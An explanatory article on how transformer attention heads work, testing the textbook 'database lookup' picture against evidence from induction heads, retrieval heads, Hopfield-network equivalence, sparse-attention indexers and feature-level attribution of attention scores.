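# What attention heads compute: the lookup picture of self-attention and the evidence against it

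## How an attention head works and why it is called a lookup

A transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, uses self-attention to move information from one place in a text to another. Many small units called attention heads do this in parallel. Textbooks commonly explain a head as a database lookup in which the head takes a query from one word, finds the word whose key matches it, and returns the value stored there. The terms "query", "key" and "value" suggest this comparison. Researchers can directly study whether trained heads work this way, since anyone with a model's weights can inspect every number that a head computes.

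### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are mostly whole words and sometimes fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from a table learned in training. The model then has one vector for each position in the text, and it turns each vector into a prediction of the next token.

The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, made up of several heads, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back in. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a score for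 every token in the vocabulary.

Layers only add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays available to later ones unless a layer in between cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head usually works with 64 or 128. Information moves between positions only in the attention layers. By the middle layers, the vector at the word "Beth" may therefore hold a good deal about the words before it. A head that reads from that position reads some or all of this information, not just the word itself.

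### One head, step by step

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, at first for machine translation. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices. Three of them produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

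The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to mix the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, which is the dot product of the query and key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The middle formula, the softmax function, exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. A head is said to attend to a position when it gives that position a large weight, and the full table of weights on a text is the head's attention pattern. The output matrix $W_O$ brings the mixture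 back to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds $h_i$ to the stream at position $i$. Models that write from left to right block out later positions by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero.

Suppose a text has three tokens, "Mary", "said" and "she", and a head with 64-entry keys is computing its output at "she". The square root of 64 is 8.

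| Token | Dot product | Score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 32 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.94 |
| said | 8 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.05 |
| she | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

(The weights add up to 1.01 only because of rounding.) Suppose for simplicity that each value has just two entries, with (10, 0) at "Mary", (0, 10) at "said" and (10, 10) at "she". The weighted sum is about (9.5, 0.6). Here the head comes close to a strict lookup, which would have returned only the value at "Mary", (10, 0).

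The head's output is close to a single value only because the scores, 4, 1 and 0, are far apart. If they had been 0.4, 0.1 and 0, in the same order, the weights would have been 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, and the output would have been close to the plain average of the three values. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so there is no threshold that a score must reach to count as a match. Scores of 104, 101 and 100 would give the same weights as 4, 1 and 0.

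Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is meant to keep gradients from becoming too small during training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 32, 8 and 0, and "Mary" would receive all but about four parts in a hundred billion of the weight. Small changes in the scores would then barely change the softmax output, so the gradients would be almost zero. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why unscaled attention did worse with long keys, and the scaling is still used.

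The translation model in "Attention Is All You Need" had a 512-dimensional stream and eight heads of 64 dimensions in each attention layer. The paper's stated reason for using several heads is that a single head has to average over everything it attends to, which blurs information from different positions. In the paper's notation, the layer stacks the eight heads' results and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into eight blocks, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the eight outputs gives exactly the same numbers. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own output to the stream.

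### Where a head attends and what it writes

Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps, and one can remove them from the formula by substitution:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{T}\,(W_Q^{T} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Two products of matrices remain. Elhage and colleagues call the first, $W_Q^{T} W_K$, the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second, $W_O W_V$, is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. In a model of the 2017 size, each circuit is a 512-by-512 matrix, but its rank (the number of independent directions it acts on) is at most 64 because everything has to pass through a 64-entry vector. A rank-1 circuit reads one direction and writes one direction. Nobody runs a model in this form, as it would be very slow, but it is useful for analysis because the circuits do not depend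 on how a head encodes its queries and keys. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the transpose of that matrix's inverse leaves all scores the same, so a query vector on its own has no settled meaning.

The two circuits share no matrices, so training can in principle change one without changing the other. The same paper illustrates this separation with a thought experiment in which a model with only attention layers runs twice on the same input. The first run records every head's attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed. In the second run, the QK circuits have no effect, and the model's output scores are a linear function of its input tokens.

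Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head that makes correct completions more likely can also make wrong ones more likely. Suppose one head in a transformer with a single attention layer helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into higher probabilities for "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit receives only the vector at "keep", so it raises both probabilities whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in these small models.

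### Where the words query, key and value come from

The vocabulary of attention is older than the transformer. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network to an external memory, a table with one vector in each row, and used the word "heads" for the network outputs that control reading and writing. To read by content, a head emits a vector and compares it with every row by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. A softmax, with an adjustable strength factor that sharpens or flattens it, turns the similarities into weights, and the head receives the weighted average of the rows. The network can retrieve a stored item by producing an approximation to part of it. Graves and colleagues called the emitted vector a key, but it corresponds to what is now called a query. Each row was both the vector to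 match and the vector to return. They deliberately made reading "blurry", with each read drawing on all rows to some degree, because this makes it differentiable and therefore trainable by gradient descent.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) scored stored items against a query by dot product and softmax, using one matrix to encode the items for matching and another to encode the content it returned. *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents* (Miller, Fisch and colleagues, 2016) then let the key and the value hold different text. For the fact that Ridley Scott directed *Blade Runner*, the key contains the film and the relation "directed by", and the value contains the director. Separating them improved accuracy on the paper's set of about 100,000 questions about films. With facts from a hand-made knowledge base, the key-value network answered 93.9% correctly, compared with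 78.5% for a memory network without separate keys and values. With Wikipedia articles as the source, the figures were 76.2% and 69.9%.

Vaswani and colleagues kept the query, key and value but dropped the external memory. In self-attention, all three come from the same vectors, which represent the text the model is processing. Miller's team had chosen by hand which words went into a key and which into a value, and had trained only the encoding, whereas nobody makes that choice in a transformer. Graves and colleagues had built a second mechanism for finding memory rows by location, though they noted that addressing by content could do this too if a row's content included its location. The 2017 transformer does roughly that. It adds a code for the position to each token's vector, and a key can carry this code like any other content.

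### The lookup picture as five claims

One can call the result a learned index. In an ordinary database, people decide how each record is described and how a search compares descriptions, but in a head, training determines both. $W_K$ sets the description under which a position can be found, and $W_Q$ sets the search. Gradient descent adjusts them together, along with $W_V$ and $W_O$, only to improve predictions, so the descriptions need not make sense to a person. A query also need not resemble the key it matches. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* (2025), which treats attention as a vector search problem, notes that queries and keys come from different computations and so lie in different spaces. For example, a verb's query could score highly with its subject's key even if the two words' vectors have little in common.

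Authors differ in how literally they take the comparison with a database. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (2026) starts from a database that returns the value whose key equals the query, and presents attention as an analogue that returns a weighted combination. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, starts from a Python dictionary, which gives an error unless the match is perfect, and loosens it to a dictionary that always returns the value of the closest key. Attention would be that second dictionary if it took the highest score alone in place of a softmax. Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, make this exact. They define lookup as

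$$\text{Lookup}(q) = v_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j \; q \cdot k_j$$

and show that softmax attention is a smoothed version of it. Picking the top position means choosing the weights that maximise the average score. Softmax weights maximise the average score plus the entropy of the weights, a quantity that is larger the more evenly they are spread. The added term makes training by gradients possible, and it also forces every weight above zero.

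*LOOKAT* (2026), which presents a method for compressing stored keys, makes the strongest version of the lookup claim. It describes attention scoring as "exactly what a vector database does" and holds that only the ranking of the scores matters, not their exact values. The ranking claim is false in general, as the invented example above shows: scores of 4, 1 and 0 have the same ranking as scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 but give very different outputs. The claim can hold approximately for heads whose top score is far ahead of the rest. Whether most trained heads are like that has to be measured.

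The picture is no straw man, then. In its working form it holds that an attention head finds the position whose key matches its query and returns the content stored there, and that amounts to five claims which evidence could contradict:

1. The attention score measures a match. The formula itself guarantees only a dot product, which depends on length as well as direction. A key that is twice as long gets twice the score from every query, a possibility that the cosine similarity of Graves and colleagues had ruled out.
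2. Softmax picks out one position or a few. It can do so, but the weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text suits the query, and many trained heads then put most of their attention on an irrelevant position such as the first token (an attention sink).
3. The head passes on unchanged the content that it finds. Taken strictly this cannot be true, since a circuit of rank 64 loses most of a 512-dimensional vector. The claim worth testing is that the part which arrives is recognisably what was there.
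4. Each head does one kind of lookup. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that their heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks", on the strength of attention patterns that they had inspected.
5. The attention weights therefore show what the model used. The 2017 paper mentions more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of self-attention. The inference is only as good as the claims before it: a large weight on a word says little if the value there is tiny, or if it mostly carries information from somewhere else.

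Some heads fit this description well. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the predicted probability of the token that followed it. Researchers still use the lookup picture. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) describes keys as determining which pairs a model accesses and values as supplying the retrieved information.

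### How researchers look inside

Testing the claims requires a way to describe what a vector contains. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents one recognisable property, such as a noun being plural. The further the vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. The vector's individual entries are poor candidates for features because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, rotating the whole stream and the matrices that act on it would not change the model's behaviour.

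To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates the model's activations, the vectors it computes on a given text, as sums of a few features from a large learned set. People or other models then label each feature based on the passages where it is active, so the labels are interpretations.

The other two tools intervene in the computation. Ablation removes the output of a component such as a head, most simply by setting it to zero, or replaces it with something uninformative, and then measures how much worse the predictions get. If they get worse, the component mattered for that text, but a result of no change is harder to interpret because another head may do the same work.

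Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Qin and colleagues used a form of it on Google's open model Gemma-3-27B. One prompt stated that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol; another stated the same about Daisy, Eve and Fiona. The researchers replaced the vectors at the first "Beth", in all layers, with those at "Eve" from the other prompt. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter, not Daisy's, and Carol were Eve's daughter. The copied vectors had carried over Eve's name but not the information that Daisy was her mother.

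## The case for lookup: theory and heads that copy

Both theory and experiment support the lookup picture. Mathematically, softmax attention can approximate a strict lookup as closely as a task requires. Researchers have also found heads in trained models that attend to one particular earlier token and copy it. Switching off a small share of a model's heads can leave it unable to find a fact in a long text.

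### Softmax as a smoothed lookup

As Niculae and colleagues show, softmax attention differs from a strict lookup only by an added entropy term. A number $\tau$, often called the temperature, can set how much that term counts. The weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ then maximise

$$\sum_j a_j s_j + \tau H(a), \qquad H(a) = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy. When $\tau$ is 0, only the first term, the average score, matters, so the best choice puts all the weight on the top position, which is the strict lookup. When $\tau$ is positive, moving a little weight from one position to another cannot improve the total at the maximum, so the derivative $s_j - \tau(\ln a_j + 1)$ must be the same for every position. Solving for $a_j$ gives weights proportional to $e^{s_j/\tau}$, and $\tau = 1$ gives the ordinary softmax.

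Lowering the temperature has the same effect as multiplying every score by $1/\tau$, and a head can do that by learning a larger query matrix. Training can therefore push a head towards a strict lookup wherever this improves predictions. The head never becomes a strict lookup, though, because an exponential is never zero. Niculae and colleagues point out that replacing the entropy with a different function from the same family allows weights of exactly zero, so the head combines only a few values.

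How far ahead does the top score have to be? Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collect recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, and several of these recipes perform an index lookup. Each position holds a number $q$ that names some position in the text, and the head has to return the value stored there. In one version, the code for position $j$ includes both $j$ and $j^2$. The query is $(q, 1)$ and the key is $(2j, -j^2)$, which gives

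$$s_j = 2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (q - j)^2$$

Suppose a head with query position $q$ gives position $j$ the score $q^2 - (j - q)^2$, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The term $q^2$ is the same for all positions, so the score is highest at $j = q$ and falls with the squared distance from it. If $q$ is 5, positions 3 to 7 score 21, 24, 25, 24 and 21. A strict lookup would return only the value at position 5. Softmax gives that position only about 56% of the weight, because its score is just 1 higher than its neighbours' scores. Multiplying the query by 10 raises the difference to 10 and the weight to 99.99%.

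A general bound covers all the recipes. If the top score leads every other score by at least $\gamma$ in a text of $n$ positions, the softmax weights differ from those of a strict lookup by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. The lead a head needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of the length. If the stored values are all 0 or 1, a lead of $\ln(8n)$, or about 16 for a million positions, keeps the error within a quarter, and the MLP that follows can round the result to the correct value.

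The number of dimensions is not much of an obstacle either. Giving every position its own dimension would take a million dimensions for a million positions, but random vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another do the same job with a number of dimensions that grows only logarithmically. One method, which encodes positions using layer normalisation (a rescaling step in transformers), works less well with softmax because the gap between its highest score and the next shrinks as the text gets longer.

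These results prove that weights for a nearly exact lookup exist, but gradient descent might never find them. Yang and colleagues collect constructions made by hand, with no trained models. At least one of these constructions does have a counterpart in trained models. Setting $q$ to the current position minus one produces a head that always attends to the previous token, and such heads carry out the first half of the induction mechanism described below.

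### Attention as an associative memory

A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, is an older model of memory. It stores a set of patterns, and when it receives an incomplete or noisy version of one of them, it updates its state until it settles on a stored pattern. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) introduced a version with continuous states and showed that its update rule is equivalent to transformer attention. With $\xi$ for the current state and $x_j$ for the stored patterns, the update is

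$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_j \frac{e^{\beta\, \xi \cdot x_j}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, \xi \cdot x_m}}\, x_j$$

If the state is a query and the patterns are keys, the fractions equal a head's attention weights when $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, a condition that *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) states explicitly. The 2020 paper proves that the number of patterns such a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, and that the network can retrieve a pattern in a single update with exponentially small error.

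The exponential in the softmax makes this possible. *Hybrid Associative Memories* (2026) compares softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the dot products directly as weights and can therefore compress the whole text into one matrix of fixed size. Suppose a query has a dot product of 1 with the right key and of about 0.1, positive or negative at random, with 10,000 others. Linear attention returns the right value plus or minus a tenth of each wrong one. If the wrong values point in unrelated directions, they add up to noise about ten times as large as the right value. If the dot products are instead multiplied by 20 and put through a softmax, the right key's exponential is about 485 million and the other 10,000 total at most 74,000, so less than a five-thousandth of the weight goes to the wrong keys. According to the paper, retrieval with linear attention starts to degrade rapidly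 once a text has more tokens than roughly the number of entries in a key. Softmax attention avoids most of this interference but has to keep every key and value in memory.

The equivalence follows from the formula, so it holds for every softmax head, including heads that retrieve nothing recognisable. Retrieval is accurate only when the stored patterns are well separated. If several keys lie close together, the update returns something near their average. A Hopfield network also returns the same kind of pattern that it compares, whereas a head compares keys but returns values, which a separate matrix produces. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) treats self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network and builds a new attention layer from the general form.

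More recently, Qin and colleagues applied the idea to trained language models. They collect all the key-value pairs a model produces for a passage, several for each position in every layer, and treat them as one memory that later tokens can access. In their family-tree prompts, a sparse set of these pairs, spread over the model, held the link between a name and its role in the family. The models used one group of pairs to get from a name to a role and a separate group to get from a role to a name. When the researchers altered the pairs, the models' answers changed as predicted, as if the models had read different facts. Qin and colleagues call these "false memories". Such results are stronger evidence than the Hopfield equivalence because they depend on what training put into the keys and values.

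*Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) borrows from the psychology of human memory to describe queries as retrieval cues, keys as indices and values as stored content. It proposes that the cues are mostly keywords, and reports that removing the keywords for a topic made models markedly worse at recalling facts about it. Removing them also damaged the models in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss in recall came from failed matches between queries and keys.

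### Induction heads, step by step

The best-understood lookup in a trained model involves two heads. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, and suppose each name is one token. An induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021 in transformers with just two attention layers. Write the text as A B … A:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head runs at B. Its QK circuit gives a high score to the position just before, so it attends to A. Its OV circuit then adds to the stream at B a mark that amounts to "preceded by A".
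2. In a later layer, the induction head runs at the second A. Its query represents the current token, A, and has a high score with any key that contains the mark "preceded by A".
3. B carries that mark, so the head attends to B.
4. The head's OV circuit converts "this token is B" into a higher score for B as the next token.

The second head could not do this alone. Nothing in the original vector for "Lovelace" says that "Ada" came before it, so an earlier head has to write this into the stream, where the key matrix of the induction head can read it. In database terms, the first head writes the index entries and the second head queries them. (This is an example of composition, which a later section treats in general.)

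The lookup picture fits closely here because the head finds a match, selects one position, and passes on the token at that position. The mechanism also works on text that a model cannot have memorised. Researchers commonly test for it with a string of random tokens that occurs twice, where the model can predict the second occurrence only by looking back at the first.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads matter for much more than repeated names. They followed transformers of many sizes through training and found that induction heads formed within a short period early on. In the same period, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, an ability known as in-context learning. In small models with only attention layers, removing the heads also removed much of this ability. For larger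 models with MLPs, the evidence was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time, so something else may have caused both. The result was influential, but the models were small by current standards and the tests mostly used literal repetition.

### A head that matches on sound

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining attention heads and used it to find induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger commercial model from Anthropic. They ranked heads by an induction score, the average attention weight that a head gives to the position a literal induction head would choose. Induction heads in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers did a "fuzzier" induction in which the earlier A only had to resemble the current one.

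One of the heads in the middle layers is active in poetry. In one poem, a line ended in "dream" and a later line contained "gleam". At "gleam", the head attended strongly to the newline after "dream". A literal induction head would have had nothing to match, since "gleam" had not appeared earlier in the text. The head also did ordinary induction in the same text, attending from the end of one "I'm" to the token that had followed an earlier "I'm".

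To find out what the head had matched, the researchers broke its attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. In a literal induction head, the largest contribution would come from "the current token is X" in the query and "the token after X" in the key. Here it came from an "ea" sound at the end of a line in the query and "newline after an 'ee' sound" in the key. They broke down the head's output in the same way and found that the main contribution came from "the current token is a newline" at the attended position, which the head converted into a prediction of a newline. This makes sense in a rhyming poem, since "gleam" probably ends its line if it rhymes with the end of an earlier one.

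Luger and colleagues conclude that all of the fuzziness is in the QK circuit. Once the head has attended somewhere, it copies just as a literal induction head does. They found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

The feature labels are interpretations, and the researchers show the detailed breakdown for only one of these heads. Still, this is good evidence for a broad version of the lookup picture, in which the QK circuit can match on any property that the stream represents and that helps with prediction, not just on identical tokens or similar meanings. But if any pair of properties can count as a match, we learn little from knowing that a head attends where its query matches a key until someone has identified the properties.

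### Retrieval heads

Induction heads use the current token to determine what to copy. When a model answers a question about a long document, the question determines what information the model needs, which can be anywhere in the document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) were inspired partly by induction heads to look for heads that handle this case.

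Wu and colleagues used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a position inside the needle and the token there is the same as the one the model is producing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9 on that test. They averaged the score over about 600 tests for each model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten depths.

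A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In every model tested, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. The set of retrieval heads mostly stayed the same after further training, including training for chat or for longer texts. Scores in a base model and in its later versions had correlations above 0.8.

The researchers then masked (ablated) heads and tested the models on needles that hadn't been used to identify the retrieval heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads had a much smaller effect. In one needle, the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of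 them masked, it gave a fluent but wrong answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

Masking also hurt performance on questions about recent news articles, reducing the accuracy measure by up to 23.1%. The effect was fairly specific to reading from the text. Masking made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training, but it did considerable damage when the model wrote out its reasoning first, presumably because the model then had to keep referring back to the question and its own earlier steps.

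Several papers from 2026 repeated the experiment on other models, some with stricter controls. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) found that masking 87 retrieval heads in the open model OLMo-2 reduced needle accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads changed nothing. In Qwen2.5, masking 58 retrieval heads reduced accuracy only to 58%, and masking random heads again caused no loss. Random heads are an imperfect control because retrieval heads may be concentrated in layers where removing any head would do damage. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) therefore compared its retrieval heads with equal numbers of heads from the same layers, on tasks that require finding and counting items in a long text. Removing the retrieval heads still did more harm.

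*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) extended the method to Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. It identified retrieval heads on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and masked them on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 0% for finding images and 9.1% for finding text. These heads therefore work at different input lengths and for images as well as text.

This evidence makes it hard to doubt that some heads find and copy tokens. It cannot show that attention heads generally do so, because retrieval heads are defined by copying. A head gets a high score only if the token it attends to is the token the model writes next. A head that finds the right sentence and writes a paraphrase, comparison or summary of it into the residual stream may score zero.

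### Finding relevant text without copying it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. They gave a model a set of passages and a question. For each head, they added up the attention weight from each question token to the relevant passages, then averaged over the question tokens. This measure does not require the head to attend to a word of the answer, or the model to write an answer. About 70 examples from a realistic test of long conversations were enough to rank the heads.

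In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also in the top 32 by the original retrieval score. Masking the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the original set had a much smaller effect, even though those heads had been chosen using the needle test. So, at least in this model, the copying score misses many of the heads that retrieval depends on.

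Zhang and colleagues also used the top 16 heads for search, ranking passages by how much attention weight they received from those heads. On the long-conversation test, the top ten results contained 91.8% of the relevant material, compared with 85.3% for a similar method that used all heads and 79.2% for the better of two separate search models. Because the ranking uses only the attention weights, not the values, it is direct evidence that the match in these heads tracks relevance to the question.

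### Different heads for different tokens

Later work also revised the idea of a fixed set of retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that only the strongest heads (12 in one version of Llama-2-7B) were active in every test, while weaker ones copied just certain parts of a needle. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same copying criterion separately to each generated token.

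| Model | Heads in total | Average number copying per token | Copied at least once | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.51 |

The overlap is the number of heads that copy at both of two consecutive tokens, divided by the number that copy at at least one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copy at any given token, but the set changes so much that 238 heads, nearly a quarter of the total, copy at some point.

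To test whether the changing set matters, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for every token, first to find which heads were copying and then to produce the token with those heads masked. This lowered needle accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B far more than masking the same average number of heads from the fixed ranking or at random. Masking some heads also caused others to start copying, often ones from the top 20 of the fixed ranking. Despite these replacements, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked heads rose to 20.

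Lin and colleagues take this to mean that the heads active at a given token are irreplaceable. The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because they chose those heads after seeing which ones attended to the token the model was about to write, while the fixed ranking had to be chosen in advance. The safer conclusion is that a model's copying ability is spread over many more heads than the original 3% to 6%, with a few that copy almost always and many that copy occasionally. Each act of copying still looks like a lookup, but it is doubtful that each head has a fixed function.

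Retrieval heads also describe some models better than others, because models differ in how concentrated the ability is in a few heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) created training data by having a model answer the same prompts with its retrieval heads on and off, then trained it to prefer the answers it gave with them on. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 46.40 to 48.68 on a benchmark of long-text tasks at 128,000 tokens. Switching off the same number of other heads when creating the data gave 47.19, so about two thirds of the gain was specific to retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B, whose retrieval scores are less concentrated in a few heads, gained less than a point at that length, and switching off random heads worked slightly better.

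### Learned indexers

Some recent models have a lookup step built into their attention layers. In ordinary attention, each token's query is compared with the key of every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. DeepSeek Sparse Attention adds a small scorer, called an indexer, that first selects a limited number of positions, and the main attention then uses only those positions. According to *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026), the models that use this method include DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3.

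The indexer has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, it computes

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\, \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

where $j$ runs over the indexer's own small heads and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each earlier token has a single key $k_s$, which all of the indexer's heads share, while the weights $w_{t,j}$ depend on the current token. The layer keeps the $k$ positions with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention on them.

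The main attention now takes the same amount of computation for each token however long the text is, but the indexer still has to score every earlier position (or every compressed group of positions, in some models). Park and Hwu found that with texts of a million tokens, scoring and selection took 53% of the time needed to process the input in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3.

Their remedy is an inverted-file index, a structure from database search. It groups similar keys into clusters, compares the query with one representative per cluster, and runs the full scorer only on the keys in the most promising clusters. An earlier method, HiSA, grouped neighbouring tokens instead. In GLM-5.3, HiSA recovered 83.9% of the positions the full indexer would have chosen from a text of 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 256,000. At a million tokens and nearly the same speed, the clustered index recovered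 17 percentage points more than HiSA in GLM-5.3 and 10 points more in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It also improved accuracy on long-text benchmarks by up to 18.4 points over HiSA. Park and Hwu compare the selected positions with the indexer's full ranking, so their recovery figures don't measure how closely those positions reproduce attention over the whole text.

Commercial models that attend in this way are strong evidence that a token usually needs only a small part of a long text at each layer. However, these models may have learned to work with few positions because their designers gave them no choice. *Inference-time sparse attention with asymmetric indexing* partly addresses this objection with measurements from a Llama 3.1 model trained with ordinary attention. Leaving aside the first token and the most recent 2,047, the top 256 of 100,000 keys received most of the attention weight in most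 heads. Heads in the first layer spread their weight much more evenly, so the researchers kept full attention there. They also warn that a strict cut-off harms queries for which many low-ranked keys together hold useful information.

Even 256 positions are many more than one, though, and a weighted average of 256 values may not resemble any of them. Sparse attention also doesn't show what the main heads compute from the selected positions. If an indexer selects every line of a document that mentions a price, one head could copy the price needed to answer the question, another could register how many prices there are, and a third could help establish which is the highest. All three would need the same positions, so the indexer would look equally successful in each case.

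## What makes a query match a key

An attention score can be high for several unrelated reasons. The score is a sum, so researchers can separate these reasons by measuring how much each term contributes.

### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call their version of this method QK attribution. It starts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream, which writes the vector at position $i$ as

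$$x_i = b + \sum_f a_f(i)\, u_f + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $u_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $a_f(i)$ is how active that feature is at position $i$, $b$ is a bias vector that is the same at every position, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the autoencoder misses. Substituting this for both vectors in the attention score, with $W = W_Q^T W_K$, and multiplying out gives

$$\sqrt{d_k}\, s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\, u_f^T W u_g + \sum_g a_g(j)\, b^T W u_g + \sum_f a_f(i)\, u_f^T W b + b^T W b + E_{ij}$$

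The first sum has one term for each pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. A term is large if both features are strongly active and the head's weights connect them strongly. If the connection is negative, the pair lowers the score. $E_{ij}$ contains every term that involves an error.

The second sum does not depend on the query's features, so it is a standing bias that gives some tokens a higher score whatever the current token is. The next two terms are the same for every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. This changes when the model rotates its queries and keys, as described below. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes a similar split, with average activations in place of $b$, and uses the second term to find the tokens that a head favours regardless of the query.

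If 50 features are active at each of two positions, the first sum has 2,500 terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that attention may depend on the balance between many positive and negative pairs, which would be hard to state as a short rule. But in one example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, a single pair was much stronger than any other. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits scores along directions taken from the heads' matrices. It found that the sums generally became sparser during training in Pythia, a family of open research models. An earlier proposal, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trains a mask to remove the pairs that do not affect the attention pattern.

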